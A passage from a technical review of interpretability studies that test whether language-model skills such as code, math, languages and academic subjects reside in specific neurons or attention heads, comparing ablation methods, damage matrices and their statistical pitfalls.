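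After the neurons for code were deleted, Mistral kept 78% of its accuracy on code and 80% on text from GitHub. It kept 86% on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, and 93% to 99% on each of 16 other kinds of text. At least when the loss on code was moderate, the damage was mostly limited to code and related text.

Pruning may become less selective as more of a skill is removed. In the image model, the researchers pruned until accuracy on a target class had fallen by 50% in one experiment and 80% in another, and selectivity was much worse at 80%. They suspect that the attention layers, which they did not prune, still carried a strong signal about the class, so suppressing it took much more damage to the feed-forward layers.

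They also scored the neurons of untrained copies of both models, whose weights were still random. The sets of neurons selected for different kinds of text overlapped in a pattern similar to the trained model's. An untrained model has learned nothing about code or medicine, so its pattern can't come from knowledge. A likely source is the text itself, since documents on similar subjects share words, and the same words activate the same random neurons. A neuron can therefore have a high activity ratio for code without having learned anything about it.

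Training lowered the overlaps in Mistral overall, but those between similar sources, such as two collections of medical papers, stayed the same or increased. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that training refines a structure that is partly present from the start. The ablations are stronger evidence of specialization than the overlaps, because they measure what the trained model can no longer do.

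### Finding heads by switching off random groups

An experimenter can switch off each part and measure the loss directly instead of relying on activity. But Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark. Choosing five heads one at a time, with a new round of tests after each choice, takes 5,120 runs. The method in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* needs as few as 100 runs.

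The researchers switch off a random group of heads, measure accuracy, restore the heads and repeat with another group. They then calculate which effects of individual heads would best explain the results. The calculation relies on two assumptions:

- **Sparsity.** Only a few heads matter much for any one task.
- **Additivity.** Switching off several heads costs about as much accuracy as the sum of their separate costs.

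Let yᵢ be the accuracy in test i and β₀ the accuracy with every head on. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in test i and 0 if it was on, and xⱼ is the unknown change in accuracy from switching off head j. With M tests, Lasso regression looks for the values that minimize

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the measured accuracies. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total size of the effects and tends to make most of them exactly zero. The heads with the most negative xⱼ appear to be necessary for the task.

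This can work with fewer tests than heads. Suppose a model with six heads has 80% accuracy when all of them are on, and the experimenter runs four tests and turns each head off in two of them.

| Test | Heads off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 80% |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 80% |

All four results follow if head 2 contributes 30 points and the other heads contribute nothing. But with six unknowns and four equations, many other solutions fit just as well. For instance, heads 1, 3, 4 and 6 could each contribute 15 points, and switching off head 5 could gain 30. The absolute effects add up to 90 in this solution and only 30 in the first, so Lasso selects the one where head 2 alone has an effect.

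The method fails when one head can do another's job. Suppose accuracy drops by 30 points only when heads 1 and 2 are both off. It then falls to 50% in test 1 and stays at 80% in the others. Every head that was off in test 1 was also off in another test, so no single head can explain the drop. In one exact fit, switching off head 1, 2 or 3 lowers accuracy by 10 points each, and switching off head 4, 5 or 6 raises it by 5 points each. This makes head 3 look as important as heads 1 and 2, although it has no effect.

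In theory, if k of N heads matter and their effects add up, the number of tests needed grows only in proportion to k log(N/k). For math problems in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers ran 100 tests, each with 2% of the heads turned off. Each head was therefore off in only about two tests, and the results are noisy. Three searches of 100 tests each found, on average, a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested individually. With 300 tests, the share rose to 53%.

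Those missing heads may matter little. Switching off the five heads found by one 100-test search caused a 48.4-point drop, about the same as the 47.9-point drop from switching off the heads found by individual testing. The heads found by the slower step-by-step search caused a somewhat larger drop of 55.4 points.

### What five heads can take away

The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three seeds, before and after the researchers switched off the five heads selected for each task. The math test consists of word problems, and the code test consists of short Python exercises.

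| Model | Math before | Math after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 22.1 | 37.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest loss on math, about 60 points. All three Qwen models lost almost all of their coding performance, but the Llama models lost about a fifth of theirs. Turning off the math heads lowered average accuracy on four general tests by at most 1.3 points, and turning off the code heads lowered it by at most 3.7 points.

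The researchers report stronger localization in larger models. In the Llama family, larger models did lose more percentage points of math accuracy, but they lost a smaller share of their starting accuracy. The 1B model lost 69%, the 3B model 62% and the 8B model 52%. In the Qwen family, the middle-sized model lost the most.

Model size seems to matter more for whether the heads serve a whole skill or just the test used to select them. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads selected on word problems also cut accuracy on plain arithmetic from 85% to 25%, while in Llama-3.2-1B it cut accuracy only from 52% to 50%. Removing the code heads lowered the 8B model's score on a second programming test by 17 points, but the 1B model's by only two.

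Two heads account for most of the effect on math in Llama-3.1-8B, and switching off both lowers the math score by 35 points. An earlier study of arithmetic in the same model found that one of them attends to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. *Compressed Sensing* found this pair in separate searches on word problems and on arithmetic. Each search listed five heads, so the shared pair is two of eight distinct heads, an overlap of 25% compared with about 0.2% by chance. This is better evidence of uniqueness than the weight masks in GPT-2 provide, and the pair also has a plausible function.

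That job is only part of doing math. In preliminary experiments, the models performed poorly when the researchers kept the heads selected for a task and switched off most of the others. By the tests in this report, the heads are necessary and fairly selective but not sufficient.

In five of the six models, the searches also found heads that many tasks depend on, which the researchers call universal heads. Switching off one in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on math, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. On one set of programming exercises, the model then answered every question with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. The researchers remove universal heads from the lists for individual skills, so the selectivity of the remaining heads is partly due to this filtering.

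A head can also look specific to a body of knowledge because of a test's format. The researchers searched for heads that models rely on to answer WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off a single head reduced accuracy on all three subjects to about chance. It did the same to accuracy on MMLU, which has a similar format and covers dozens of other subjects, but lowered accuracy on math word problems by only 1.3 points. An experimenter who had tested only biology and math might have concluded that the head stored knowledge of biology. Llama-3.1-8B had no such head, and switching off five heads selected for each WMDP subject lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.2 points.

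### Why one search points to neurons and the other to heads

Pochinkov and Schoots found that whole heads were the least selective parts to prune. They repeated the comparison with a more lenient score that ignored the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as right if the correct token was among the top ten. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between code and general text was 66 points for feed-forward neurons, 38 for attention neurons and only 15 for whole heads. *Compressed Sensing* concludes that skills are localized in heads rather than individual neurons, but it searched only heads, so it doesn't show that neurons would have done worse.

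Pochinkov and Schoots select heads by averaging the activity scores of each head's neurons, which reveals little about what the head contributes. A head that fetches the first number in a sum may be just as active on other text, where it fetches something else. Its activity ratio would then be close to 1, even if switching it off ruins the model's arithmetic.

They also measure damage differently. Selective pruning counts the tokens the model predicts correctly, while the head search counts the problems it solves. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens and one wrong token spoils it. If accuracy per token falls from 99.5% to 97%, the share of problems solved falls from 78% to 22%, assuming that errors are independent. Damage that barely lowers token accuracy could therefore look like the loss of a skill when measured by problems solved.

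The targets may also depend on different components. Code differs from ordinary text at almost every token, and feed-forward neurons respond to the contents of the residual stream at each position. A word problem is mostly ordinary English, and the hard part is combining numbers from different places. Attention does this, so a few heads can be a bottleneck. This would also explain why Llama-3.1-8B had no strong heads for hazardous knowledge. It explains the Qwen results on programming less well, unless writing a working program also depends on such a bottleneck.

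The amount removed also differs. Five heads are about 0.5% of those in Llama-3.1-8B, while 2% would be about 20 heads. Selective pruning doesn't filter out universal heads, and deleting even one of those could harm performance on general text as much as on code.

A fair comparison would search neurons and heads using the same model, target and measure of loss. The tie in Pythia suggests that the advantage of feed-forward neurons over attention neurons may not extend to models trained without dropout.

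### Keeping one skill and deleting the rest

If a skill had its own neurons, an experimenter could also keep those and delete the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI* to make small, specialized models from large, general ones.

The researchers first trained small networks on an artificial task. The input is a string of bits, some of which select groups of the other bits. The network must output whether the selected groups contain an odd number of ones. The training data covered two unrelated sets of groups, each with simple problems about one group and harder problems that combined three.

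They then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one of the combined problems and briefly retrained the network on that problem. Even after deleting as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, they could often recover part of the unwanted one. How much the skills overlapped in the neurons they used depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly.

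Training on the wanted problem with an added penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights toward zero together let the networks tolerate heavier pruning. The unwanted skill also no longer came back, so the task did not require the entanglement.

Skills that build on each other are harder to remove separately. In a related experiment, 27 of 40 networks learned a problem that combined four groups when they also trained on the simple problems, but none of the 40 trained only on the combined problem learned it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks solve the simple problems first and then combine the answers. If so, deleting the neurons for a simple problem would also damage performance on the combined one. They stress that the task is contrived, but shared basic skills could also be why Python is hard to separate from other code.

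In a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, they tried to preserve the ability to predict Python. They used gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron mattered for Python, then deleted those that mattered least. Performance on Python fell quickly even when they deleted a small share of the neurons, but further training on Python restored it. After a moderate amount of this training, models that had lost randomly chosen neurons did as well as models that had lost the neurons estimated to matter least.

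Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that they could identify with their scores. The scores correlated only moderately with the actual effects of deleting neurons, so they may have missed some structure. The retraining could also have erased an early advantage of the targeted pruning. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unknown which other skills survived.

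Their scores also differed from those in selective pruning. They ranked neurons by how important they are for predicting Python, whether or not they also matter for other text, while selective pruning looks for neurons that matter more for code than for other text. Llama could have such neurons and still need most of its others to predict Python, since programs contain English comments and arithmetic as well as Python syntax.

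## Which domains have neurons of their own

Removing one skill and checking one control shows little about what the removed neurons do for other skills. A fuller experiment finds a set of neurons for each of several domains, ablates each set in turn, and tests the model on every domain each time. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each ablated set and a column for each domain tested. The diagonal cells show how much ablating a domain's neurons harms that domain, and the other cells show the harm to the other domains. If the domains have neurons of their own, the large values should all be on the diagonal.

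### Double dissociation

Two domains, A and B, form a double dissociation if removing A's neurons harms only A and removing B's harms only B. The term comes from neuropsychology, which draws conclusions about the mind from patients with brain damage. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients with reading problems. One could read every regular word and invented word but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Either patient alone might show only that some words are harder and are affected first by any damage. The pair makes that explanation unlikely, and neuropsychologists have often taken such pairs as evidence for separate modules.

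The classic objection is Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). Plaut damaged an artificial network that had learned to read 40 words by way of their meaning, with concrete words represented by more features of meaning than abstract ones. A group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the right meaning. Cutting connections from the letters to the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. But neither part was reserved for either kind of word. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words, having more features, made better use of the clean-up connections and so depended less on the direct route.

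Bullinaria accepts this result and thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged places modules. They are not modules under the definition used here, because both kinds of word need both places. A diagonal damage matrix can therefore arise when domains use the same parts and differ only in how much they rely on each.

It can also arise from unequal damage. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, but as damage increases, performance declines early and slowly on the first task and late and steeply on the second. A lightly damaged network may then do better on the second task than on the first, and a heavily damaged network may do the reverse. But the lightly damaged network still outperforms the other on both tasks. To rule this out, one should check that the largest value in every column of the matrix, as well as in every row, is on the diagonal.

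Double dissociations can also appear by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve of results. Bullinaria found that such accidents disappear in networks with many more units than the task needs. Language models are large, but a search over millions of possible masks can still find rare combinations, and the GPT-2 fact masks came from training that rewarded sparing the control. The two main studies below choose neurons without considering the damage to other domains, so this objection applies less to them. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, and that each case should be judged on its merits.

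### Languages and school subjects

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) computes damage matrices for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. One set covers English, Python code, Spanish and Chinese. The other covers four groups of academic subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

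For each feed-forward neuron, they measured M(d), its mean absolute activation on text from domain d. The neuron's share for that domain is

share(d) = M(d) / [M(1) + M(2) + M(3) + M(4)]

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that is equally active on all four domains has a share of 25% for each. If its mean activations are 0.9 on Chinese and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the others, its share for Chinese is 0.9/1.5 = 60%. Armstrong and colleagues count a neuron as strongly selective if its share exceeds 60%, which means that it is more than 4.5 times as active on one domain as on the average of the other three.

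They set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest activity overall, because deleting those harms every domain. Then, for each domain, they zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares. They subtracted the damage done by random deletion from every cell of the matrix, so a value of zero means the ablation did as much harm as random deletion.

| | Languages and code | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
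| Neurons with a share above 60% | 0.65% to 1.14% | none of 939,008 |
| Largest overlap (IoU) between two sets | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Average damage to the set's own domain | 1.82 to 3.37 nats | 0.121 to 0.181 in accuracy |
| Average damage to other domains | −0.060 to +0.006 nats | 0.031 to 0.076 in accuracy |

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an increase of x nats in a model's average loss multiplies its perplexity by eˣ. The average damage on the diagonal therefore multiplied perplexity by about 6 in Qwen, 9 in Llama and 29 in Mistral. The largest cell is Chinese in Mistral, where an increase of 8.58 nats multiplied perplexity by more than 5,000. The same mask raised perplexity on English by only about 1%, again compared with random deletion. No ablation in GPT-2 came close to this combination of damage and selectivity.

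The paper's ratios of diagonal to off-diagonal damage, which reach 595 to 1, are less impressive than they look because the off-diagonal average combines positive and negative values and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Llama has the lowest ratio, 37 to 1, because its other domains did slightly better than under random deletion, which is not a sign of weaker separation.

The low overlaps also follow largely from the formula. A neuron's shares add up to 100%, so it can't have a high share for two domains. Two random sets of 2% would overlap by 1%, and the language sets overlap by less than that. But the subject sets do too, apart from biomedicine and elementary science, even though the subject domains supposedly have no neurons of their own.

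The paper is also inconsistent about how much of the damage comes from the top 2% of neurons. The introduction gives about 94% of the maximum damage, while the results section gives an average of 72%. For Chinese in Mistral, one of the cases where damage built up fastest, the 2% mask did 91.6% as much damage as a 20% mask. Damage to English built up much more slowly in every model, so the average is very unlikely to be higher than the figure for Chinese, and 72% is more plausible.

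The neurons for Spanish and Chinese lie mostly in the last layers, where the model selects its next word, whereas the neurons for English and code are spread more evenly. The language tests measured only how well the model predicted text, so the Chinese mask may remove the ability to produce Chinese without removing much of the ability to understand it. A test with questions in Chinese and answers in English could check this.

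### The subject matrices are not quite flat

Ablating a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points more than random deletion did, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points more. These figures assume that the reported accuracies are fractions of one, as they evidently are. Armstrong and colleagues describe the subject matrices as flat, but the ratio is above 1 and at most 2.4 in every model.

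Removing the neurons for elementary science hurt every subject, which accounts for some of the damage outside the targeted domains. The paper attributes this to questions that depend on general vocabulary and common sense. But a row that is equally high in every column raises the diagonal average and the off-diagonal average by the same amount, so it can't explain the gap between them.

The metric also makes large effects less likely for subjects. Accuracy on four-choice questions can't fall much below 25% unless the model systematically avoids the right answer, while loss on Chinese text can rise a long way.

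Even so, the subject sets are weak candidates for modules. Together, the four sets contain about 8% of all neurons, but only 1% of neurons have a share above 38.8% for any subject. At least seven eighths of the ablated neurons must therefore have been less than twice as active on their own subject as on the others.

A model can represent the subject of a question without any strongly selective neurons. Armstrong and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, and it identified the subject with more than 85% accuracy. A probe can combine slight preferences from thousands of neurons. It may also detect only vocabulary, since a question that mentions enzymes is probably about biomedicine whether or not the model can answer it.

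### Code neurons and mathematics

To see whether the sets support abilities beyond predicting text, the researchers gave the ablated models 150 mathematical word problems in English. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Neurons ablated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
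| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points compared with random deletion, and it was the only ablation with a large effect in all three models. With 150 problems, each score has a standard error of about four points, so most of the smaller differences could be noise.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. A simpler possibility is that these neurons handle digits and operators, which are common in both Python and worked solutions but rare in the texts for the other three domains. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

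In Llama, removing the Chinese neurons also lowered accuracy by 10 points more than deleting random neurons did. The researchers suggest that Llama learned some mathematics from Chinese text, but they are assuming what its training data contained.

### Kinds of reasoning in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) groups 46 tasks by the human brain networks they are thought to engage. Eight tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and simple code. Nine test reasoning about the physical world, such as whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone will feel after losing a competition. The paper studies six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

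To find the neurons for a task, they used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if each neuron took its value from a slightly different problem:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is).
2. Run the model on both prompts and record each feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
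3. Calculate the gradient, which is how fast the model's preference for the right answer over the other one changes as the neuron's activation changes.
4. Multiply the difference between the neuron's two activations by the gradient, and add up the results for all the pairs in the task.
5. Keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

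Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Its score for this pair is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Another neuron with the same activations but a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.025, because changing its activation barely affects the model's choice of verb. A neuron with an activation of 3.0 on both prompts scores zero, however important it is for grammar in general. The scores are linear approximations, which let the researchers assess all the neurons together instead of patching them one at a time.

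Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Since the sets are equal in size, these overlaps mean that tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their neurons and tasks in different domains about 6%. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only 0.05%. Different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, and even two tasks in one domain use mostly different neurons.

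Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons found for one task while the model worked on another. They did this by replacing the neurons' activations with the values from the altered version of the problem being tested. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The model-by-model figures in the supplement average 23.5 and 2.7. The last column of the table shows the effect of ablating neurons found for other domains.

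| Domain | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop caused by other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The differences are in the expected direction along both rows and columns, so unequal damage doesn't explain them. For social reasoning, they are not statistically significant. The test is also more demanding than the one on GPT-2's fact masks, because the neurons are never found and tested on the same task. Neurons found with one kind of arithmetic problem also affect other formal tasks, as expected if they serve a domain rather than a particular list of prompts.

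The size of the damage depends heavily on the replacement values. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the neurons' values with their means and with zeros. The table shows the drop on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Values from the altered problem | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
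| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing the neurons' values with those from the altered problem pushes the model toward a specific wrong answer. Replacing them with means or zeros produces drops two to eight times smaller. Drops on other domains' tasks are also small, from 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the effect is still selective. But the model loses only two to four points on physical reasoning, so it can evidently do most of it without these neurons. They are better described as able to cause errors in their own domain than as necessary for it.

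### GPT-2 on the same tasks

In their supplement, Han and colleagues apply the method to GPT-2 small as a baseline. They count a pair as solved only if the model ranks the right answer higher on both prompts, so guessing would solve 25%. GPT-2 solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. It did worse than guessing on those three because it usually ranked the same answer higher on both prompts.

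In GPT-2, overlap within domains was 2.7 times as high as overlap between domains. When the researchers left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Leaving out any other domain made little difference. GPT-2 therefore separates language from the three kinds of reasoning, but doesn't clearly separate those three from one another. The standardized effect size was 0.37 in GPT-2, or 0.17 without the language tasks, and at least 0.68 in the large models. This gap is smaller than the order of magnitude the researchers claim in the supplement.

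Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on being able to solve the tasks and is not an artifact of the prompts. The baseline shows that shared words in the prompts aren't enough to produce the four groups in every model, but it is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 is organized. Attribution patching identifies neurons that switch the model from one answer to another, and on most of the reasoning tasks GPT-2 didn't switch answers. The method had little to find there, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-2 has separate neurons for the knowledge it does have.

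### How far the two studies conflict

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that academic subjects have no neurons of their own, and Han and colleagues conclude that kinds of reasoning do, but some of their results differ less than these conclusions suggest. In Han and colleagues' study, ablating neurons for physical reasoning lowered scores by 16 points within the domain and 4 outside it. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, ablating neurons for a subject lowered scores by 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 on the others. The comparison is rough because Armstrong and colleagues subtract the effect of random damage and test the same domain that they used to choose the neurons.

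Part of the difference comes from what they mean by a domain. A history question and a biology question may require the same operations, such as reading English, recalling a fact and choosing a letter, even though the facts differ. Adding numbers and judging whether someone feels ashamed are different operations. A model could use separate neurons for different operations and still store facts from every subject in the same neurons. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the academic subjects include mathematics and formal logic, which should require different reasoning from history.

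The two measures also pick out different neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 when the answer to a sum is 81 and 1.0 when it is 82, and it averages 2.0 on text of every kind. Attribution patching could rank it near the top for arithmetic, but its share for every domain would be 25%. A neuron that is constantly on for Chinese text has a high share for Chinese, but attribution patching scores it zero if its activation doesn't change between two versions of a problem.

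Armstrong and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a question. They left out the answer choices because, in a pilot that included them, the measure had picked up the model's answer letter instead of the subject. Their measure may therefore describe how a model processes a question more than how it produces the answer. Han and colleagues looked only at the last token before the answer.

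The result also depends on how many neurons are ablated. Armstrong and colleagues ablated 2% at a time, 20 times the share that Han and colleagues used. When Han and colleagues widened their selection in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.05% to 5%, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage fell from about 13 to 2.6. That is close to the 2.4 that Armstrong and colleagues found for subjects, so a large mask could hide a small group of specialized neurons.

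Model size might explain some of the difference, since the smallest model in the larger study has more than three times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. But among the six large models, separation didn't grow with size. The ratio was 6.1 at 24 billion parameters, 11.4 and 12.3 in the two models with 32 billion, and 8.5 at 123 billion. Damage to languages grew with size in the three smaller models, but those models come from three different families, so size may not be the cause.

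The null result for subjects is therefore probably due at least partly to the measure. It is strong evidence that no neurons in these three models are much more active on one subject than on the others, but weak evidence that no neurons matter more for one subject. Running attribution patching in the same models on pairs of biology questions and pairs of history questions would test the second claim directly.

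### Domain neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, divide their feed-forward layers into many small networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router sends each token to a few experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for domain neurons inside the experts of six models. They used chat, code, Chinese text, and text about mathematics and medicine.

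Their score estimates how much a neuron adds to the residual stream. For each token, they multiply the neuron's activation by the router's weight for its expert. They square these products, add them up, take the square root, and multiply by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. Unlike a raw activation, the score reflects how strongly the neuron writes to the stream.

Ablating the top 10% of neurons for code in every layer reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in all six models, two of which had started above 95% on one of the tests. Doing the same for mathematics reduced accuracy on word problems to about 1% or less. Ablating a random 10% of neurons never lowered any test score by more than 16 points.

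This is strong evidence that the models depend on these neurons, but it doesn't show much about how selective they are. Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on its own domain, so they measured only the diagonal of the damage matrix. They also ranked neurons by their importance to one domain without comparing it with their importance to others, so the mathematics set can include neurons that the model needs for everything. In a slightly smaller selection of 6.25%, on average only 28% to 40% of a domain's neurons were unique to that domain's set.

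Medicine is the closest of the domains tested to an academic subject, and its results are hard to interpret. Accuracy on a test of medical research questions fell by 5 to 38 points in five models. In the sixth, which had been answering "maybe" to nearly every question, accuracy rose from 15% to as high as 46% because the model stopped doing so. That is still below the 55% it would have scored by always answering "yes".

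### Whether token statistics explain the separation

Armstrong and colleagues propose that domains get their own neurons "where and only where" the training data was already divided at the token level. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so learning one changes weights that the other seldom uses. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on either updates mostly the same weights.

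This fits their results, but they proposed it to explain those results and didn't vary the training data to test it. Spanish shares an alphabet with English and not with Chinese, yet in Llama and Mistral the Spanish neurons overlapped more with the Chinese set than with the English one. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the overlaps are all below 0.3%. The researchers suggest that Spanish and Chinese both need neurons in the last layers to produce their vocabulary.

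Data from Han and colleagues are stronger evidence against "only". Their most selective neurons are those for language tasks, which use ordinary English, just as the physical and social tasks do. The researchers also checked whether similar wording could explain the overlaps. They sorted the tasks into four groups by shared neurons and compared these groups with the four intended domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.12 for grouping by the words in the prompts and 0.39 for the best measure of similarity in meaning.

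Zhou and colleagues tested the role of individual tokens more directly. They measured how many of a domain's top neurons reappeared in a second sample from the same domain, and how many appeared in samples from other domains. They then repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample, presumably punctuation and similar tokens. Between 74% and 91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained, so the current token is not its main cause. A neuron's response to a comma depends on the surrounding text, and perhaps on its subject. The vocabulary of the passage could still explain the gap, because a comma in Chinese text follows Chinese words.

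Format could also explain these results, and neither study fully rules it out. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free text in the same domain. Two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67% of their top neurons, but samples in different formats shared only 35%. Seven of the nine physical tasks in Han and colleagues' study use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, which may account for some of the overlap among them.

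A weaker version of the token explanation is still plausible. Distinct vocabularies would encourage separate neurons, particularly neurons active almost exclusively on one kind of text, but other differences between tasks could do so too. One could test this by training two small models on the same material, one with a separate vocabulary for each subject, and comparing their damage matrices.

### An attempt to locate financial knowledge

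Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their four broad subject groups might hide structure at a finer scale. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, had looked for much narrower knowledge, such as who runs which company. Their method takes the embedding of a word such as "CEO" and finds the neurons whose weights point in the most similar direction, without running the model. It assumes that neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are in the same space as the word embeddings, so they can be searched by word.

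They zeroed the closest matches in eight models and asked each model to name the chief executives of 500 large companies. As a control, they tested the models on national capitals. The table shows accuracy after removing 2% of the units, chosen by their incoming weights. The figures are apparently percentages of the intact model's accuracy.

| Model | Chief executives, targeted | Chief executives, random | Capitals, targeted |
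|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 41 | 83 | 88 |
| OPT-6.7B | 7 | 87 | 100 |
| Bloom-176B | 15 | 87 | 99 |

The effect is weakest in GPT-2, but still much larger than that of random deletion. With capitals as the only control, one could conclude that these models have neurons for financial knowledge.

An appendix with more controls makes this much less convincing. In the five smaller models, the same ablation lowered accuracy by about 10 points on capitals but about 50 on stock symbols. The average drop over four control tasks was 30 to 40 points, which implies that accuracy on film directors and book authors also fell by some 30 to 50 points each. Of these tasks, only stock symbols are part of finance, though the questions about directors and authors also ask for the name of a person connected with something.

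Armengol-Estapé and colleagues argue that the method still works, because the target lost more than any control. But the search word, "CEO", also appears in the task, where the model has to name a company's CEO. Neurons whose incoming weights resemble "CEO" may help the model recognize what it has to name. If so, removing them would make the question harder to understand but leave the names in place. Asking who runs each company, without using the word "CEO", would help distinguish this from a loss of the names themselves.

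## Whether the removed weights are where the knowledge was stored

If deleting some weights makes a model lose a fact, it is natural to infer that those weights stored it. The "CEO" neurons show one way this can go wrong, and the same doubt applies to the fact masks in GPT-2. Deleting weights could make the model less likely to complete "A house is a" with "building" for at least three reasons:

- The weights held the association. Given "house", they added a signal for "building" to the residual stream.
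- The weights helped to retrieve it. They may have moved information about "house" to the last position, where later layers look up the category. The association is still in the model, but this sentence no longer reaches it.
- Deleting the weights causes interference. They may have held down the scores of other words, which now drown out the right one.

Interference can make the right word much less likely without changing its score. A model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each word's score and dividing by the total. If the right word, "building", contributes 148 to the total and all other words contribute 1,000, its probability is 12.9%. If a deletion raises the other words' contribution to 10,000, the probability falls to 1.5% and the perplexity rises almost ninefold, although the score for "building" hasn't changed. Neither perplexity nor the suppression loss used to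 train the masks can distinguish this from removal of the fact.

### Where a fact shows up and where editing works

One way to test the inference is to locate a fact by some other method and see whether intervening there works best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, did this with causal tracing, a form of patching:

1. Run the model on a sentence about the Space Needle, and record the probability of "Seattle" as its location. In their example, it is 92.3%.
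2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighboring layers, and measure how far the probability recovers.

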